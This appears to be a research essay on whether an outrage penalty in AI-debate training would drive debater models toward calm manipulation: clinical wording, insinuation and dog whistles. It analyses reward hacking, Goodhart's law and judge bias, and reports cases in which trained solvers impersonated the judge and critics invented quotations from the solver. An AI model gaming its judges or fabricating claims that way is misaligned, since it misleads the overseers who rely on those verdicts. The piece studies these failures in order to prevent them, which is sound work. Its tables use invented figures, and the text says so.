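Even silence can be a dog whistle. In *Silent Dogwhistles*, Klieber (2024) imagines a politician who once held a controversial opinion. When an interviewer asks about it, she stays silent for ten seconds and then changes the subject. She hopes that most viewers will see a polite refusal to answer and that her old allies will understand she hasn't changed her mind, and she can tell anyone who complains that she didn't say anything.

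Klieber distinguishes silence from leaving something out while talking about something else, which is closer to selective emphasis. In a written debate, a debater that ignores the question "Are you calling us traffickers?" and moves on to waiting lists has left something out. Only an empty turn would count as silence in Klieber's sense, and it would contain no words for an outrage classifier to score.

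### Can a listener detect one?

Philosophers disagree about how dog whistles work, and so about what it would take to notice one.

Jason Stanley thinks a word can pick up a second layer of meaning. If news reports keep pairing "welfare" with pictures of Black people, the word comes to convey that Black people are lazy, without putting that idea up for discussion. If he is right, the message is present whenever anyone uses the word, a competent speaker of the language should be able to recognize it, and a trainer could catch most dog whistles with a list of words.

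Torices objects that people can't plausibly deny what is built into the meaning of their words, yet politicians deny dog whistles convincingly. Someone who says "She's a politician, but she's honest", for example, can't deny having suggested a contrast between being a politician and being honest. Saul adds that adverts like the Horton one make viewers' existing prejudice count for more, but don't seem to make viewers more prejudiced.

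Justin Khoo thinks that a dog whistle means only what it appears to mean, and that listeners infer the rest from what they already believe. A judge who believes that a steward has no right to sell what belongs to God will conclude, on hearing that we are stewards of our bodies, that nobody may sell a kidney. A judge without that belief won't draw the conclusion, so an observer would need to know what the audience believes to detect the dog whistle, and a list of words wouldn't be enough. But Khoo's account doesn't easily explain why "inner city" stirs racial attitudes when "densely populated, high-crime, urban areas" doesn't, although both describe the same places.

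Robert Henderson and Elin McCready emphasise what a choice of words reveals about the speaker. A religious judge who hears "stewards" may simply take the debater for a fellow believer, or may also read a more specific religious message into the sentence. People who know which group talks that way could detect this kind of dog whistle even if they don't share the group's views, as a former churchgoer might.

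Saul and Torices think that covert dog whistles bring to mind an attitude the listener already holds. Torices suggests that this happens through associations built up by repetition, which would explain why two phrases for the same place can have different effects. If they are right, a covert dog whistle contains no message to decode, so a judge won't find one by asking what the debater meant. A researcher would have to compare the votes of judges who heard the argument with the phrase to those of similar judges who heard it without.

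These accounts don't necessarily conflict, since overt and covert dog whistles may work differently. But a detector designed for coded messages could miss a covert dog whistle even if it interpreted every word correctly.

### Evidence from politics

In a 2005 study, Jon Hurwitz and Mark Peffley asked Americans whether to spend money on prisons for violent criminals or on programmes against poverty. For half the participants, the question said "violent inner city criminals". Answers were related to people's racial attitudes only when the question included "inner city". In that version, people who held negative stereotypes of Black people were more likely to favour prisons, and people with more liberal racial attitudes were more likely to oppose them.

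An average over all the judges could therefore hide the effect. If "inner city" pushes half of a panel toward a debater and the other half away, the total vote may barely move. A trainer would have to know something about each judge's outlook to detect the phrase's effect.

Nicholas Valentino, Vincent Hutchings and Ismail White (2002) tested versions of a campaign advert that criticised wasteful government spending, keeping the words the same and changing the pictures. Seeing the advert increased the influence of racial resentment on which candidate viewers preferred, even when the pictures showed medical files and the Statue of Liberty. Saul concludes that talk of government spending has itself become a dog whistle. If so, banning the phrase would be unworkable, because people need to discuss what governments spend. Pictures that contradicted the racial stereotype removed the effect, so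 context can sometimes counter a dog whistle that can't be banned.

Bethany Albertson (2015) studied religious appeals like "wonder-working power". According to Torices's summary, both open and coded religious messages persuaded people who shared the speaker's religious background. Open messages didn't persuade outsiders, but coded ones persuaded them as well as a similar speech with no religious content did.

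Tali Mendelberg argues that covert racial appeals weaken once someone names them. Dukakis was well ahead of Bush in the polls before the Horton story and fell behind as it spread. Late in the campaign, the civil rights leader Jesse Jackson called the advert racist, and Dukakis recovered somewhat, though not enough to win. Polls move for many reasons, so these shifts alone prove little. Mendelberg also found that seeing more of the advert had strengthened the link between racial resentment and support for Bush, and that the link weakened after Jackson spoke. In her experiments, racial resentment was related to viewers' policy preferences after a covertly racial advert but not after an openly racial one.

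Gregory Huber and John Lapinski (2006) challenged the claim with experiments in which covert appeals were no better than open ones at making racial attitudes influence people's views on policy. Mendelberg defended the original finding. Valentino, Fabian Neuner and Matthew Vandenbroek (2018) found that open appeals had become about as effective as covert ones, and suggested that the norm against openly racist language had weakened. Torices likewise expects disguise to matter less as tolerance of open prejudice grows.

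The dispute matters for debate because naming a covert dog whistle can disarm it only if the judge would be ashamed of the attitude behind it. A judge who believes that our bodies belong to God has no reason to feel ashamed when the opponent points out that "stewards" is religious language. Naming this overt dog whistle could still help, because Albertson's results suggest that the other judges would find the argument less persuasive once they heard it as religious.

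### Dog whistles that nobody meant

A debater in training can learn to use dog whistles without planning to, though politicians may choose them deliberately. If speeches that contain "stewards" win slightly more often, training makes the word more likely, whether or not anything in the model represents why it works. Saul's category of unintentional dog whistles is therefore more important for debate than her category of intentional ones. She defines an unintentional dog whistle as an unwitting use of words that has the same effect as an intentional one.

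During his 1964 presidential campaign, Barry Goldwater often spoke in favour of "states' rights", which Saul attributes more to his libertarianism than to racism. In the South, the phrase also suggested opposition to racial integration, so his staff could broadcast clips of him using it to win over segregationists. Training an AI debater also selects words for their effect, as Goldwater's staff did, but it doesn't require anyone to know what the effect is.

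Other people can spread a dog whistle without knowing it. Saul calls this amplification, and the news programmes that replayed the Horton advert are the main example. In a debate, the opponent might quote the phrase to answer it. A model acting as judge might repeat it while writing out its reasons, adding to its own exposure.

Whether training would favour dog whistles depends partly on who the judges are. In this example, a panel of three religious judges and seven secular ones could hear the religious case against payment made in three ways. The chances that each kind of judge votes against payment are invented.

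| Wording | Religious judge | Secular judge | Panel average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No religious content | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Coded ("stewards, not owners") | 80% | 50% | 59% |
| Open ("God forbids us to sell our bodies") | 80% | 30% | 45% |

The numbers follow the pattern Albertson found. The coded wording does best on the mixed panel. The open wording does just as well with a single religious judge, and the coded wording gains nothing with a single secular judge. An overt dog whistle therefore has an advantage only when the audience is divided.

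Even with only one judge per debate, if the trainer draws that judge at random from the same ten, the coded wording will still win 59% of the time on average, and training will favour it just as it would with a panel. A fixed model, like the judge that Kenton and colleagues used, gives a debater less opportunity to exploit differences in outlook.

The outrage penalty also adds a style classifier to the debater's audience. Even with only one judge, a debater gains from wording whose meaning the judge understands but the classifier fails to detect. The classifier is then in the same position as the outsiders who heard nothing unusual in Bush's speech.

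Torices points out that covert dog whistles can target everyone who hears them, so they don't need a divided audience. They rely on a conflict within the listener between an attitude and the principles that would reject it. It is unclear whether a model acting as judge has such conflicts, but its training text contains the same repeated associations that Torices thinks make covert dog whistles work on people.

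### Can language models decode them?

In *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* (2023), Julia Mendelsohn and colleagues compiled a glossary of more than 300 dog whistles and tested whether GPT-3, an early large language model, could identify and explain them. GPT-3's success varied widely with the type of dog whistle and the group targeted. They also showed that hateful content could escape toxicity detection when it used coded terms.

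GPT-3 is now several generations old, and current models probably know most of the codes that researchers have published, but more recent results suggest that indirect references are still a problem. On average, the detectors in SoftHateBench caught fewer calm hostile texts when the target group was referred to indirectly, and the models that Skórski and Landowska tested often missed appeals to sanctity. Neither study tested dog whistles specifically. A model may easily recognise a code it has learned, but a phrase that a debater found by chance in training wouldn't be in any glossary.

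A detector could also flag coded language where there is none. Environmentalists call people stewards of the land without meaning anything religious, and a doctor might say "stewards of our bodies" to encourage exercise. Even the intended audience can disagree about what a phrase conveys. When Saul presented the "wonder-working power" example in the United States, some Christians agreed that Bush was attributing the power of Christ to the American people, while others said that this reading would make the sentence heretical. Anyone scoring a model's decoding of that sentence would have to decide which group was right.

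## Why a penalty can move an appeal instead of removing it

A debater can put payment beyond discussion without sounding angry, through clinical wording, selective emphasis, insinuation or a dog whistle. This doesn't yet show that an outrage penalty would fail, because training favours whatever wording earns the most reward. The argument that it would favour the calm versions has five steps:

1. The penalty depends only on the wording of a speech.
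2. The judge's vote depends mostly on what the speech conveys.
3. Some calm wordings persuade the judge almost as well as open outrage.
4. Training can find those wordings.
5. Neither the opponent nor the judge makes the debater pay for using them.

If all five are true, the outrage score will fall much further than the influence the trainer wanted to reduce. The argument fails if any one is false. For example, if calm wordings persuade nobody, the penalty works as intended.

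### How the best wording changes with the penalty

Suppose a debater arguing against payment can give four kinds of speech. For each, the table shows an invented chance of winning (W), an invented outrage score (C), and the reward, W − λC, at four values of λ. The speech with no appeal argues only about administrative costs.

| Speech | W | C | λ = 0 | λ = 0.2 | λ = 1 | λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
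| Open outrage | 0.62 | 0.90 | **0.62** | 0.44 | −0.28 | −3.88 |
| Clinical wording | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.60 | **0.58** | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Insinuation | 0.58 | 0.05 | 0.58 | 0.57 | **0.53** | 0.33 |
| No appeal | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.47 | **0.35** |

A different speech does best in each column. The debater switches from one to the next at the value of λ where their rewards are equal. For outrage and clinical wording:

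0.62 − 0.90λ = 0.60 − 0.10λ, so λ = 0.02 / 0.80 = 0.025

By the same calculation, the debater switches from clinical wording to insinuation at 0.02 / 0.05 = 0.4, and from insinuation to no appeal at 0.08 / 0.02 = 4.

At λ = 0.2, the trainer would see the outrage score fall 89%, from 0.90 to 0.10. The appeal's influence, measured as the gain in win rate over the speech without an appeal, would fall only 17%, from 12 percentage points to 10.

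A trainer who had tested only open outrage and no appeal would expect a much better result. With only those two speeches available, the debater switches to no appeal at λ = 0.14, so a weight of 0.2 would seem more than large enough. When calm appeals are also available, the debater gives up the appeal only at a weight about 29 times as large.

A weight that large would also suppress legitimate arguments. Suppose the plain moral argument wins 56% of the time and scores 0.30 because it mentions poverty and pressure. It then beats the speech with no appeal only if λ is below 0.06 / 0.27 = 0.22. Above that, the debater does better by leaving out the moral argument and talking about administrative costs, even though the penalty is far too small to remove clinical wording or insinuation.

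At λ = 4, the plain moral argument incurs a penalty of 1.2, which is more than the reward for a guaranteed win. A debater that won every debate with it would earn −0.20, less than the −0.12 it would earn by losing every debate without any appeal.

These results depend on the assumption that the calm appeals win 60% and 58% of the time, and nobody has measured either figure.

### Goodhart's law

The example illustrates Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to lose its value once it becomes a target. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) explains how this happens when developers train language models. People care about many features of a text, but a reward compresses them into one number, so very different texts can get the same score. For example, a careless grader might accept both a valid proof and a fabricated one.

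An outrage classifier might give 0.1 to both "Payment would need strict safeguards" and "Payment is inadmissible". The penalty then gives the debater no reason to prefer either sentence, so the choice depends entirely on which wins more often. There is fairly good evidence that classifiers can miss this kind of difference, since detectors often miss calm hostility. A better classifier could probably tell the two sentences apart, but it would have to judge what they convey, and the penalty would no longer be a penalty on wording.

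In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguish four ways in which a measure can fail. All four could affect an outrage penalty:

- *Regressional*: the measure contains random error, so selecting for good scores also selects for lucky ones. Some of the speeches with the lowest outrage scores are calm, and others are speeches the classifier happened to underrate.
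- *Extremal*: the measure works in ordinary cases but not in extreme ones. If most calm tweets are harmless, a low score is a good sign on Twitter. It may mean little for a polished debate speech that is calmer than almost anything in the classifier's training data.
- *Causal*: the measure goes along with the thing that matters without causing it. Angry words and unthinkability framing often appear together, but taking out the angry words leaves the framing in place.
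- *Adversarial*: someone with a different goal exploits the measure. The debater's reward depends on winning, so it benefits from any speech that keeps its influence and scores low.

More training data for the classifier would help with the first two problems but not the causal one, because even a classifier that recognised angry wording perfectly would not flag "inadmissible".

The best-known measurements of Goodhart's law in language models come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton. They used one large reward model as a stand-in for human judgment, trained smaller reward models to imitate it, and then optimised a language model against the smaller ones. As the language model moved further from its starting point, its scores from the smaller models kept rising, while its score from the large one rose at first and then fell.

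Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that a measure can be wrong without being exploitable. If an outrage classifier scored every speech 0.2 too low, the angriest speeches would still receive the largest penalties. Errors do harm when they favour speeches that also win. A classifier that underrated outrage only in dull, unpersuasive speeches would do little harm.

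### Is anger what makes the appeal work?

Some evidence suggests that people respond to what a speaker conveys even when the words are harmless. The land sellers studied by Rogers and colleagues drew almost the same false conclusion from a true but misleading answer as from a lie. In the experiment by Gorodnicheva and colleagues, a milder word kept most of its effect after they adjusted for its emotional tone. But neither experiment involved an appeal to the unthinkable, where anger may matter more.

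There is a good case that cooler language weakens the appeal. A judge may avoid weighing payment for fear of being judged as harshly as Tetlock's hospital director. "Only a monster would put a price on a body" makes that threat plain. "Compensation falls outside the range of admissible options" suggests at worst that a judge who considers payment has misunderstood the rules, and most people would rather seem mistaken than monstrous. If fear of contempt is the main reason the appeal works, a debater that cools its language also loses most of its influence. The experiments on euphemism, jargon and anger don't settle this, since their effects were modest or inconsistent.

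This objection weakens the argument less than it first appears to, because a debater can benefit from a calm appeal even if it is much less persuasive than outrage. At λ = 0.2, clinical wording raises the penalty by only 0.014 compared with a speech with no appeal, so the debater benefits if it raises the chance of winning by more than 1.4 percentage points. For an insinuation, the threshold is only 0.4 points.

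But the objection does matter for how much harm the calm appeals do. Suppose they each add 3 points instead of 10 and 8. The debater would still use them, but the appeal's influence would fall from 12 points to 3. Most trainers would be pleased with that, even though the appeal had moved rather than disappeared. The penalty fails badly only if the calm versions keep most of that influence.

### How model judges respond to tone

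When the judge is a model, anger may not help the debater at all. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) gave seven language models pairs of answers to mathematics and science questions. Both answers were meant to be correct, but one was clearer. The models then judged versions in which GPT-4-Turbo had rewritten one answer in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone. The table shows how often each judge picked the clearer answer.

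| Judge | Neither answer emotional | Clearer answer emotional | Other answer emotional |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 87% | 71% | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 99% | 38% | 99% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 94% | 18% | 98% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 97% | 42% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98% | 38% | 99% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 97% | 27% | 99% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 99% | 30% | 99% |

Every judge except GPT-3.5 Turbo usually switched away from the clearer answer when that answer was made emotional. Anger had the largest effect. When the clearer answer was angry, the median 2026 judge kept its original verdict only 20% of the time, compared with 56% when it was cheerful.

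If debate judges react in the same way, open outrage shouldn't be at the top of the earlier table. Suppose it won 45% of debates instead of 62%. The debater would then prefer clinical wording even without a penalty (λ = 0). Its outrage scores would be low with or without the penalty, so low scores would not show that the penalty had worked.

Some of this dislike of emotion may be reasonable. One of the angry rewrites begins by asking whether the writer really has to spell out the answer, which is rude as well as angry. Lukassen and colleagues point out that the rewrites may also have made the answers less clear, and the two answers in each pair differed in clarity to begin with. Anger is out of place in an arithmetic problem but may not be in a debate about exploitation. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) used models as simulated jurors in controversial criminal cases and found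 that a defendant's emotional statements could help or backfire.

In another test, Lukassen and colleagues told the judge that 60% to 90% of people preferred the worse answer. This is closer to a calm appeal such as "no decent person would consider it" than an angry tone is, because both are claims about what other people think. Among the five judges from 2026, the statement changed only 1 to 6 verdicts in 100 beyond what chance would explain.

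In the other test, the 2026 judges tended to turn away from an answer when an invented citation was added to it, even though a citation might be expected to make the answer sound more authoritative. If they are equally suspicious of "inadmissible", clinical wording may persuade model judges less than the example assumes. But that suspicion may not carry over, because a judge can doubt a citation when its source looks fake, and "inadmissible" cites no source.

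Cheaper judges may be easier to sway. Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of writing an explanation. The typical one costs about a thirty-seventh as much as a 2026 language model, which would appeal to a trainer with a huge number of debates to judge. The claim about what most people prefer changed between 3% and 27% of these models' verdicts, and it often moved their probabilities by more than 10 percentage points without changing the verdict. A trainer who used those probabilities as W would reward the debater for these smaller shifts too.

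### Confidence without emotion

These results seem to conflict with those of Kenton and colleagues, whose critics learned in training to use capitals and emphatic language on a model judge. Emphasis may have helped because it made the critics sound confident, which a debater can do without sounding upset.

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, tested confidence and emotion separately, using pairs of answers that people had already ranked. In one test they rewrote the worse answer to sound more confident and the better one to sound less confident. In another they did the same with emotional tone. They counted how many of each judge's correct verdicts became wrong. The table shows results for some of the 18 judges.

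| Judge | Worse answer more confident | Worse answer more emotional |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.9% | 5.5% |
| o4-mini | 10.3% | 8.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 11.6% | 6.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 35.3% | 22.3% |
| Selene-1-Mini (trained to judge) | 43.8% | 20.6% |
| Prometheus-7B (trained to judge) | 68.4% | 51.4% |

Confidence overturned more correct verdicts than emotion did for all 18 judges, though sometimes by less than a point. This supports the worry about clinical wording, since "Compensation falls outside the range of admissible options" sounds very confident but expresses no emotion.

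The size of the effect depends heavily on the judge. Strong general models were seldom fooled, while some small models trained specifically to judge were fooled often. The figures for the strong models may include verdicts that would have changed anyway, because Zhou and colleagues did not subtract the changes that come from asking again. All of these judges date from 2025 or earlier.

If the judge is strong, calm appeals may therefore be less of a problem than the worked example suggests. But AI debate relies on a judge that is weaker than the debaters, and neither study asked its judges about a taboo.

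### Can training find the calm wordings?

A debater could pick up clinical wording without planning to, just as it could pick up a dog whistle. This can happen only if some of its speeches already contain that wording, which seems likely because models learn to write partly from committee reports and other official prose.

In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) show how readily a model can pick up a formal style. They trained Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no legal questions but rewarded it only for citations, legal jargon and length. The reward rose from about −0.5 to 1.7 during training, while a separate score for correct answers stayed near zero. The average response went from 0.09 to 1.08 legal terms and from 107 to 193 words.

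Accuracy also fell from 50% to 7%, but this doesn't mean that the model had become worse at law. It usually reached the limit of 256 tokens (words or parts of words) before it gave its answer. It gave an answer in the required form only 11% of the time, down from 90%. About two-thirds of those answers were correct, compared with 56% before training, though there were only about 35 of them.

Sahoo and Shenk rewarded their model directly for using jargon, whereas a debater under an outrage penalty would have to discover that jargon wins. Wahi reports a closer case, in which a judge scored how well an AI system explained the defects it had found. After a change to its instructions, the system adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary, and the share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, although the system was no more precise at identifying defects. Nobody had retrained the model,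 so a small change in wording can sometimes be enough to exploit a judge.

Wen, Ke and colleagues (2023), in *Unveiling the Implicit Toxicity in Large Language Models*, report more encouraging results for the penalty. When only a toxicity classifier's penalty guided training, the model mostly turned to harmless text. Toxic responses fell from more than half to about a fifth, although classifiers missed a larger share of those that remained. When a second reward favoured harmful content, toxic responses stayed common and classifiers missed more of them than before.

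An outrage penalty alone would resemble the first case, and the debater would probably just express less outrage. Debate is more like the second case because the debater also earns W, which rewards an appeal, but only when the appeal helps it win. If a plain argument wins just as often, the debater gains nothing by making the appeal. Unlike a debater, the model that Wen and colleagues trained had no opponent that could benefit from exposing it.

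Another reason for doubt is that a judge's votes measure persuasiveness imprecisely. Kenton and colleagues estimated W from eight votes per debate. If a speech has a 60% chance of winning each vote, an estimate from eight independent votes will typically be off by about 17 percentage points. Training would need about 25 debates with each wording to detect a 10-point advantage at two standard errors, and about 600 to detect a 2-point advantage. Real debates would require more, because some questions are easier to win than others.

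Over a long training run, a debater could see enough debates to learn that a clinically worded appeal wins more often than no appeal. It would learn much more slowly whether clinical wording beats insinuation. Unlike the judge's votes, the penalty isn't noisy, because a fixed classifier always gives the same speech the same score. Outrage scores would therefore probably fall before the debater learned which calm wordings win. A trainer who checked the judge's votes only at that stage might wrongly conclude that the penalty had removed the appeal.

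### What an opponent changes

The argument also assumes that the debater's calm appeals go unchallenged. AI debate gives the opponent a reason to challenge them, and the study by Kenton and colleagues is the best evidence on how well this works. They trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash to debate before a weaker judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite.

Without a critic, the solver learned to write comments in which it pretended to be the judge or an opponent. It did this in about 90% of its solutions by the time training was 30% complete, and in almost all of them by 60%. The judge's own evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

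With a critic, the solver did not develop these tactics. Its accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when it was rewarded for matching known answers. Debate thus closed about 45% of the gap between the other two methods. Kenton and colleagues consider it more important that accuracy then stayed near its peak, whereas without a critic it fell while the reward rose. This matters because a trainer who has no known answers to check can't tell when to stop training.

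The critic also had to be trained for debate to help. In preliminary experiments, debate with an untrained critic did no better than training without one. A debater's calm appeals might therefore work well at first and then lose their force as the critic learns to answer them.

However, the critic also exploited the judge. In a post about the study, Kenton and colleagues describe critiques in which it demanded a ruling against the solver because of a "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw". Many critiques also pointed out real mistakes. In most runs, the critic's instructions were to confirm correct solutions, but its reward depended on defeating the solver, and by late in training it rarely conceded. Simply telling a debater not to insinuate might fail for the same reason.

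The closest thing to a test of an outrage penalty is the word limit Kenton and colleagues placed on the critic. Accuracy fell sharply without a limit, but not with limits of 50, 100 or 150 words.

The result is evidence against the idea that a debater will always find another way to exploit the judge. The critic was most aggressive at 150 words, where it sometimes dominated the debate, so tighter limits may have made its language less aggressive as well as shorter. But the result may not carry over to a penalty on outrage, because an outrage classifier is easier to fool than a word count.

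The nuance lost under the limit would matter in the kidney debate. A debater can call payment "inadmissible" in one word, but the opponent needs many more to explain that no authority has ruled it out and then persuade the judge to consider the extra transplants.

### When the judge is weak

Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its response to under 50 words. The critic then relied mainly on bluffs. It invented quotations from the solver or falsely claimed that the solver had misread the question, and the judge often accepted these claims.

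Giving the solver a chance to reply made the judge's verdicts more reliable, and accuracy came close to what debate achieved with the normal judge. The solver's replies were full of capitals and accusations against the critic, so the debates became more heated even as the judgments improved. A high outrage score therefore doesn't always mean that someone is misleading the judge, and an outrage penalty might have discouraged the replies that were helping.

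Even an opponent that recognises a bad argument may have trouble convincing the judge. In another experiment, Kenton and colleagues used the correct answers to train the critic. It learned fairly well to say whether a solution was right when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for getting the judge to reach the right verdict. They suggest that the judge may have been too hard to sway, or its votes too noisy to learn from. An opponent could similarly know that "inadmissible" has no authority behind it and still fail to persuade the judge of that.

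Liu and colleagues make the related point that exposing a flaw helps only if the judge recognises it as one. Most of their judges failed to spot the manipulated side, but no opponent had pointed it out to them.

These opponents all argued about questions with a right answer, so the solver could show its working and the judge could check it. Kenton and colleagues warn that without such an answer, a model judge may find it much harder to tell a sound argument from a merely plausible one. An opponent in the kidney debate can correct a false statistic but can't prove that payment deserves consideration. The evidence that an opponent will punish calm appeals is therefore much stronger for mathematics than for questions of value.

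After training, Kenton and colleagues keep only the solver's first answer and discard the critic, so they don't mind if the critic lies as long as the solver's answers improve. On a question of value, the critic's appeals could still affect those answers. If calling payment "inadmissible" regularly defeats any solver that recommends paying donors, the solver will learn only that recommending payment loses, and will stop recommending it. Users would then get a calm answer against payment, with no outrage for a classifier to find.

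## Judging what is conveyed and not only how it sounds

A trainer who wants to prevent this outcome should penalise the influence of claims that a debater conveys but doesn't defend, rather than penalising angry wording. A debater defends a claim by stating it openly and giving a reason that the opponent can attack. The reason doesn't have to be a good one, because the judge decides whether it is.

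"Only a monster would put a price on a body" and "Compensation falls outside the range of admissible options" both convey that payment is not up for discussion, and neither gives a reason. They would incur the same penalty if they swayed the judge equally. "Payment may press poor people into a risk they would otherwise refuse" would incur no penalty, even if the debater said it angrily, because it gives a reason.

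Call this influence U. It is the debater's chance of winning with the undefended claim, minus its chance with the same speech without the claim. The reward becomes:

R = W − λU

In the earlier example, clinical wording won 60% of the time and a speech with no appeal won 50%, so U is 0.10. At λ = 1, the clinical speech earns 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.50, the same as the speech with no appeal. The plain moral argument has a U of zero and keeps its 0.56. Because U and W are both measured in chances of winning, the trainer no longer has to guess how many wins a point of outrage is worth.

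A trainer can't observe U directly in a speech, so they have to estimate it or find some way to make the claim explicit. Researchers have proposed several ways to do this, but no published experiment seems to have tried them on debaters that had learned to appeal to the unthinkable.

### Writing out the claims

One option is to pass each speech to a separate model, the restater, which lists every claim the speech conveys, including the unstated ones. The judge then rules on the list. For "One may ask who has always taken an interest in the organs of the poor," the list might look like this:

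| Claim | Does the speech convey it? | Ground given |
|---|---|---|
| Someone may ask who has taken an interest in poor people's organs | Yes, openly | None needed |
| Traffickers have long bought organs from the poor | Yes, by implication | None |
| Payment would endanger the poor | Yes, on any reasonable reading | None |
| Supporters of payment are like traffickers | On one reading | None |
| The bill's sponsors take money from traffickers | No | None |

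The last row is the restater's mistake, because it states a worse accusation than the one the speech hints at. A judge who trusts the list would blame the debater for a slander it never made. By Camp's test, the debater is responsible for the third row, but the restater should mark the fourth only as possible, since the remark could also mean that payment would attract traffickers.

Restating a speech's claims in plain words should work well on clinical wording. If the speech calls payment "inadmissible", the restatement is "Nobody should consider payment", and it becomes obvious that no reason was given. If the speech uses selective emphasis, the restater can point out that it describes three coerced donors and gives no total, but can't supply the total. If the judge sees only the restated claims, even a covert dog whistle such as "inner-city donors" should lose its effect, as long as the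 restater doesn't copy the phrase.

Models that missed calm hostility caught far more of it once they had the missing premise in writing, which is some reason for optimism. But the restater has to find that premise itself. Feng and Hunter (2026), in *Identifying Implicit Premises for Logical Reconstruction of Argument Graphs*, have a language model propose missing premises and then translate them into logical formulas, to check whether they connect one statement to another. This could remove premises that don't connect the statements. It couldn't settle what the kidney debater meant, because the comparison with traffickers and the milder prediction about them both lead to a vote against payment. *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining* (2026) reports that recovered premises can also be trivial. A judge reading thirty lines like "Poor people have organs" may overlook the important one.

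A restater may also miss the insinuation altogether. Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models*, collected 271 remarks that imply something and asked models whether the implied belief was true. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. On remarks from real conversations, the best model was right 60% of the time and people were right 78% of the time. Invented exchanges were easier, with the best model at 81% and people at 91%.

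Models can also find an insult where none was meant. In *DRInQ*, Arai and Ren (2026) gave twelve models a question, a short description of who was asking it, and five things the speaker might have meant. In one case, an older sibling confidently asks a younger one, who is struggling with heavy groceries, "Do you need me to carry some of your shopping?" People took this as an offer of help, but one model chose "You clearly can't handle that by yourself." On 400 hard cases, the best model agreed with the human consensus 67% of the time, compared with 88% for individual people. Prompts that asked for charity, caution or step-by-step reasoning helped small models considerably but larger ones hardly at all, so telling a restater to be fair may not be enough.

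A simpler kind of restatement changes only the style. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026), GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini each rewrote consumers' complaints about financial companies in 36 styles, which suggested writers of different ages, places, education and social status. Each model then decided from its own rewrites whether the writer should get nothing, some action, or money. A third system, which had written none of the rewrites, also decided. Putting every complaint into one plain style before the decision shrank GPT-4o-mini's gap between more and less educated styles by 94%, and its gap between high- and low-status styles by 87%, with almost no loss of sensitivity to facts. In the third system, however, this reversed two of the gaps. A restater can therefore remove one slant and add another, and a trainer would discover this only by testing the restater with the judge that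 will read its output.

### Comparing verdicts on two versions

A trainer can also measure how much wording affects the judge's rulings by having it rule on each debate twice, once as written and once with one debater's speeches rewritten in plain language. In an invented example, a model judge does this for 200 debates, with no memory of the other version. The trainer also has it rule on the original a second time to find out how often its ruling changes when the wording doesn't.

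| Comparison | Same verdict | Debater loses the vote | Debater gains the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, then plain rewrite | 160 | 30 | 10 |
| Original, then original again | 184 | 8 | 8 |

The rewrite changed 40 verdicts, or 20%, with a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points. The judge's inconsistency accounts for 8 of those 20 points, which leaves about 12 for the wording, give or take 7.

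This subtraction can fail when the judge is undecided. Suppose that in every debate, the judge has a 50% chance of voting for the debater after reading the original and a 30% chance after reading the rewrite. Two rulings on the original would then differ half the time, and so would one ruling on the original and one on the rewrite. The rate of changed verdicts would therefore not show the effect of the wording.

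The trainer should therefore also look at the direction of the changes. The debater lost 30 votes and gained 10 when its language became plain, a net loss of 20 votes in 200, or 10 percentage points (with a margin of error of 6). Random changes tend to cancel out in the net figure, but so do the effects of a phrase like "inner city", which attracts some judges and repels others, so the trainer needs both the number of changed votes and the net change.

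Both numbers measure the effect of wording, but U concerns the effect of a claim. If the plain rewrite reads "Nobody should consider payment", the unthinkability framing remains and may still be winning votes. A third version should replace that claim with harmless material of the same length. Suppose the debater wins 116 of the 200 votes with the original, 96 with the plain rewrite and 84 with the claim removed. The wording then adds 10 percentage points and the bare claim another 6, so U is 0.16.

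The versions have to differ in only one respect, which is hard to achieve. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) includes instructions for a companion test, in which a model rewrites a scientific sentence to claim more than its evidence supports while keeping the facts, the tone and roughly the length. A debate version might change "outside the range of admissible options" to "outside the range of preferred options". The second phrase is just as clinical but makes a much weaker claim. A judge who votes the same way after both sentences is probably responding to the tone.

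Priest's complaints show how well such comparisons can work with model judges. GPT-4o-mini gave the same decision on identical text 97.2% of the time. When the same complaint was written in two styles, its decisions about money differed in 3.8% of cases, and GPT-5-mini's differed in 6.3%. Changing the relevant facts had at least 49 times the effect of the largest average gap between styles. These results are reassuring about ordinary differences in style, but the complaints weren't written to make an option seem unthinkable.

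The rewrites sometimes changed the facts by accident. Claude Opus 5.5 flagged a change that could affect the decision in 3.3% of the restyled complaints, and GPT-5.2 flagged one in 11.7%. Leaving out the flagged texts hardly reduced the disagreement between versions, so altered facts were probably not the main cause. They might be in a kidney debate, where changing "three donors" to "some donors" changes the evidence.

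Testing with human judges takes more people, because nobody can read a speech and then judge its rewrite afresh, so each version needs its own readers. With 200 people reading each version, the 10-point difference would have a margin of error of almost 10 points instead of 6. Liu and colleagues used separate readers for their detective debates. The speaking order must also stay the same across versions, since their judges chose the manipulated side 67% of the time when it spoke first and 50% when it spoke second.

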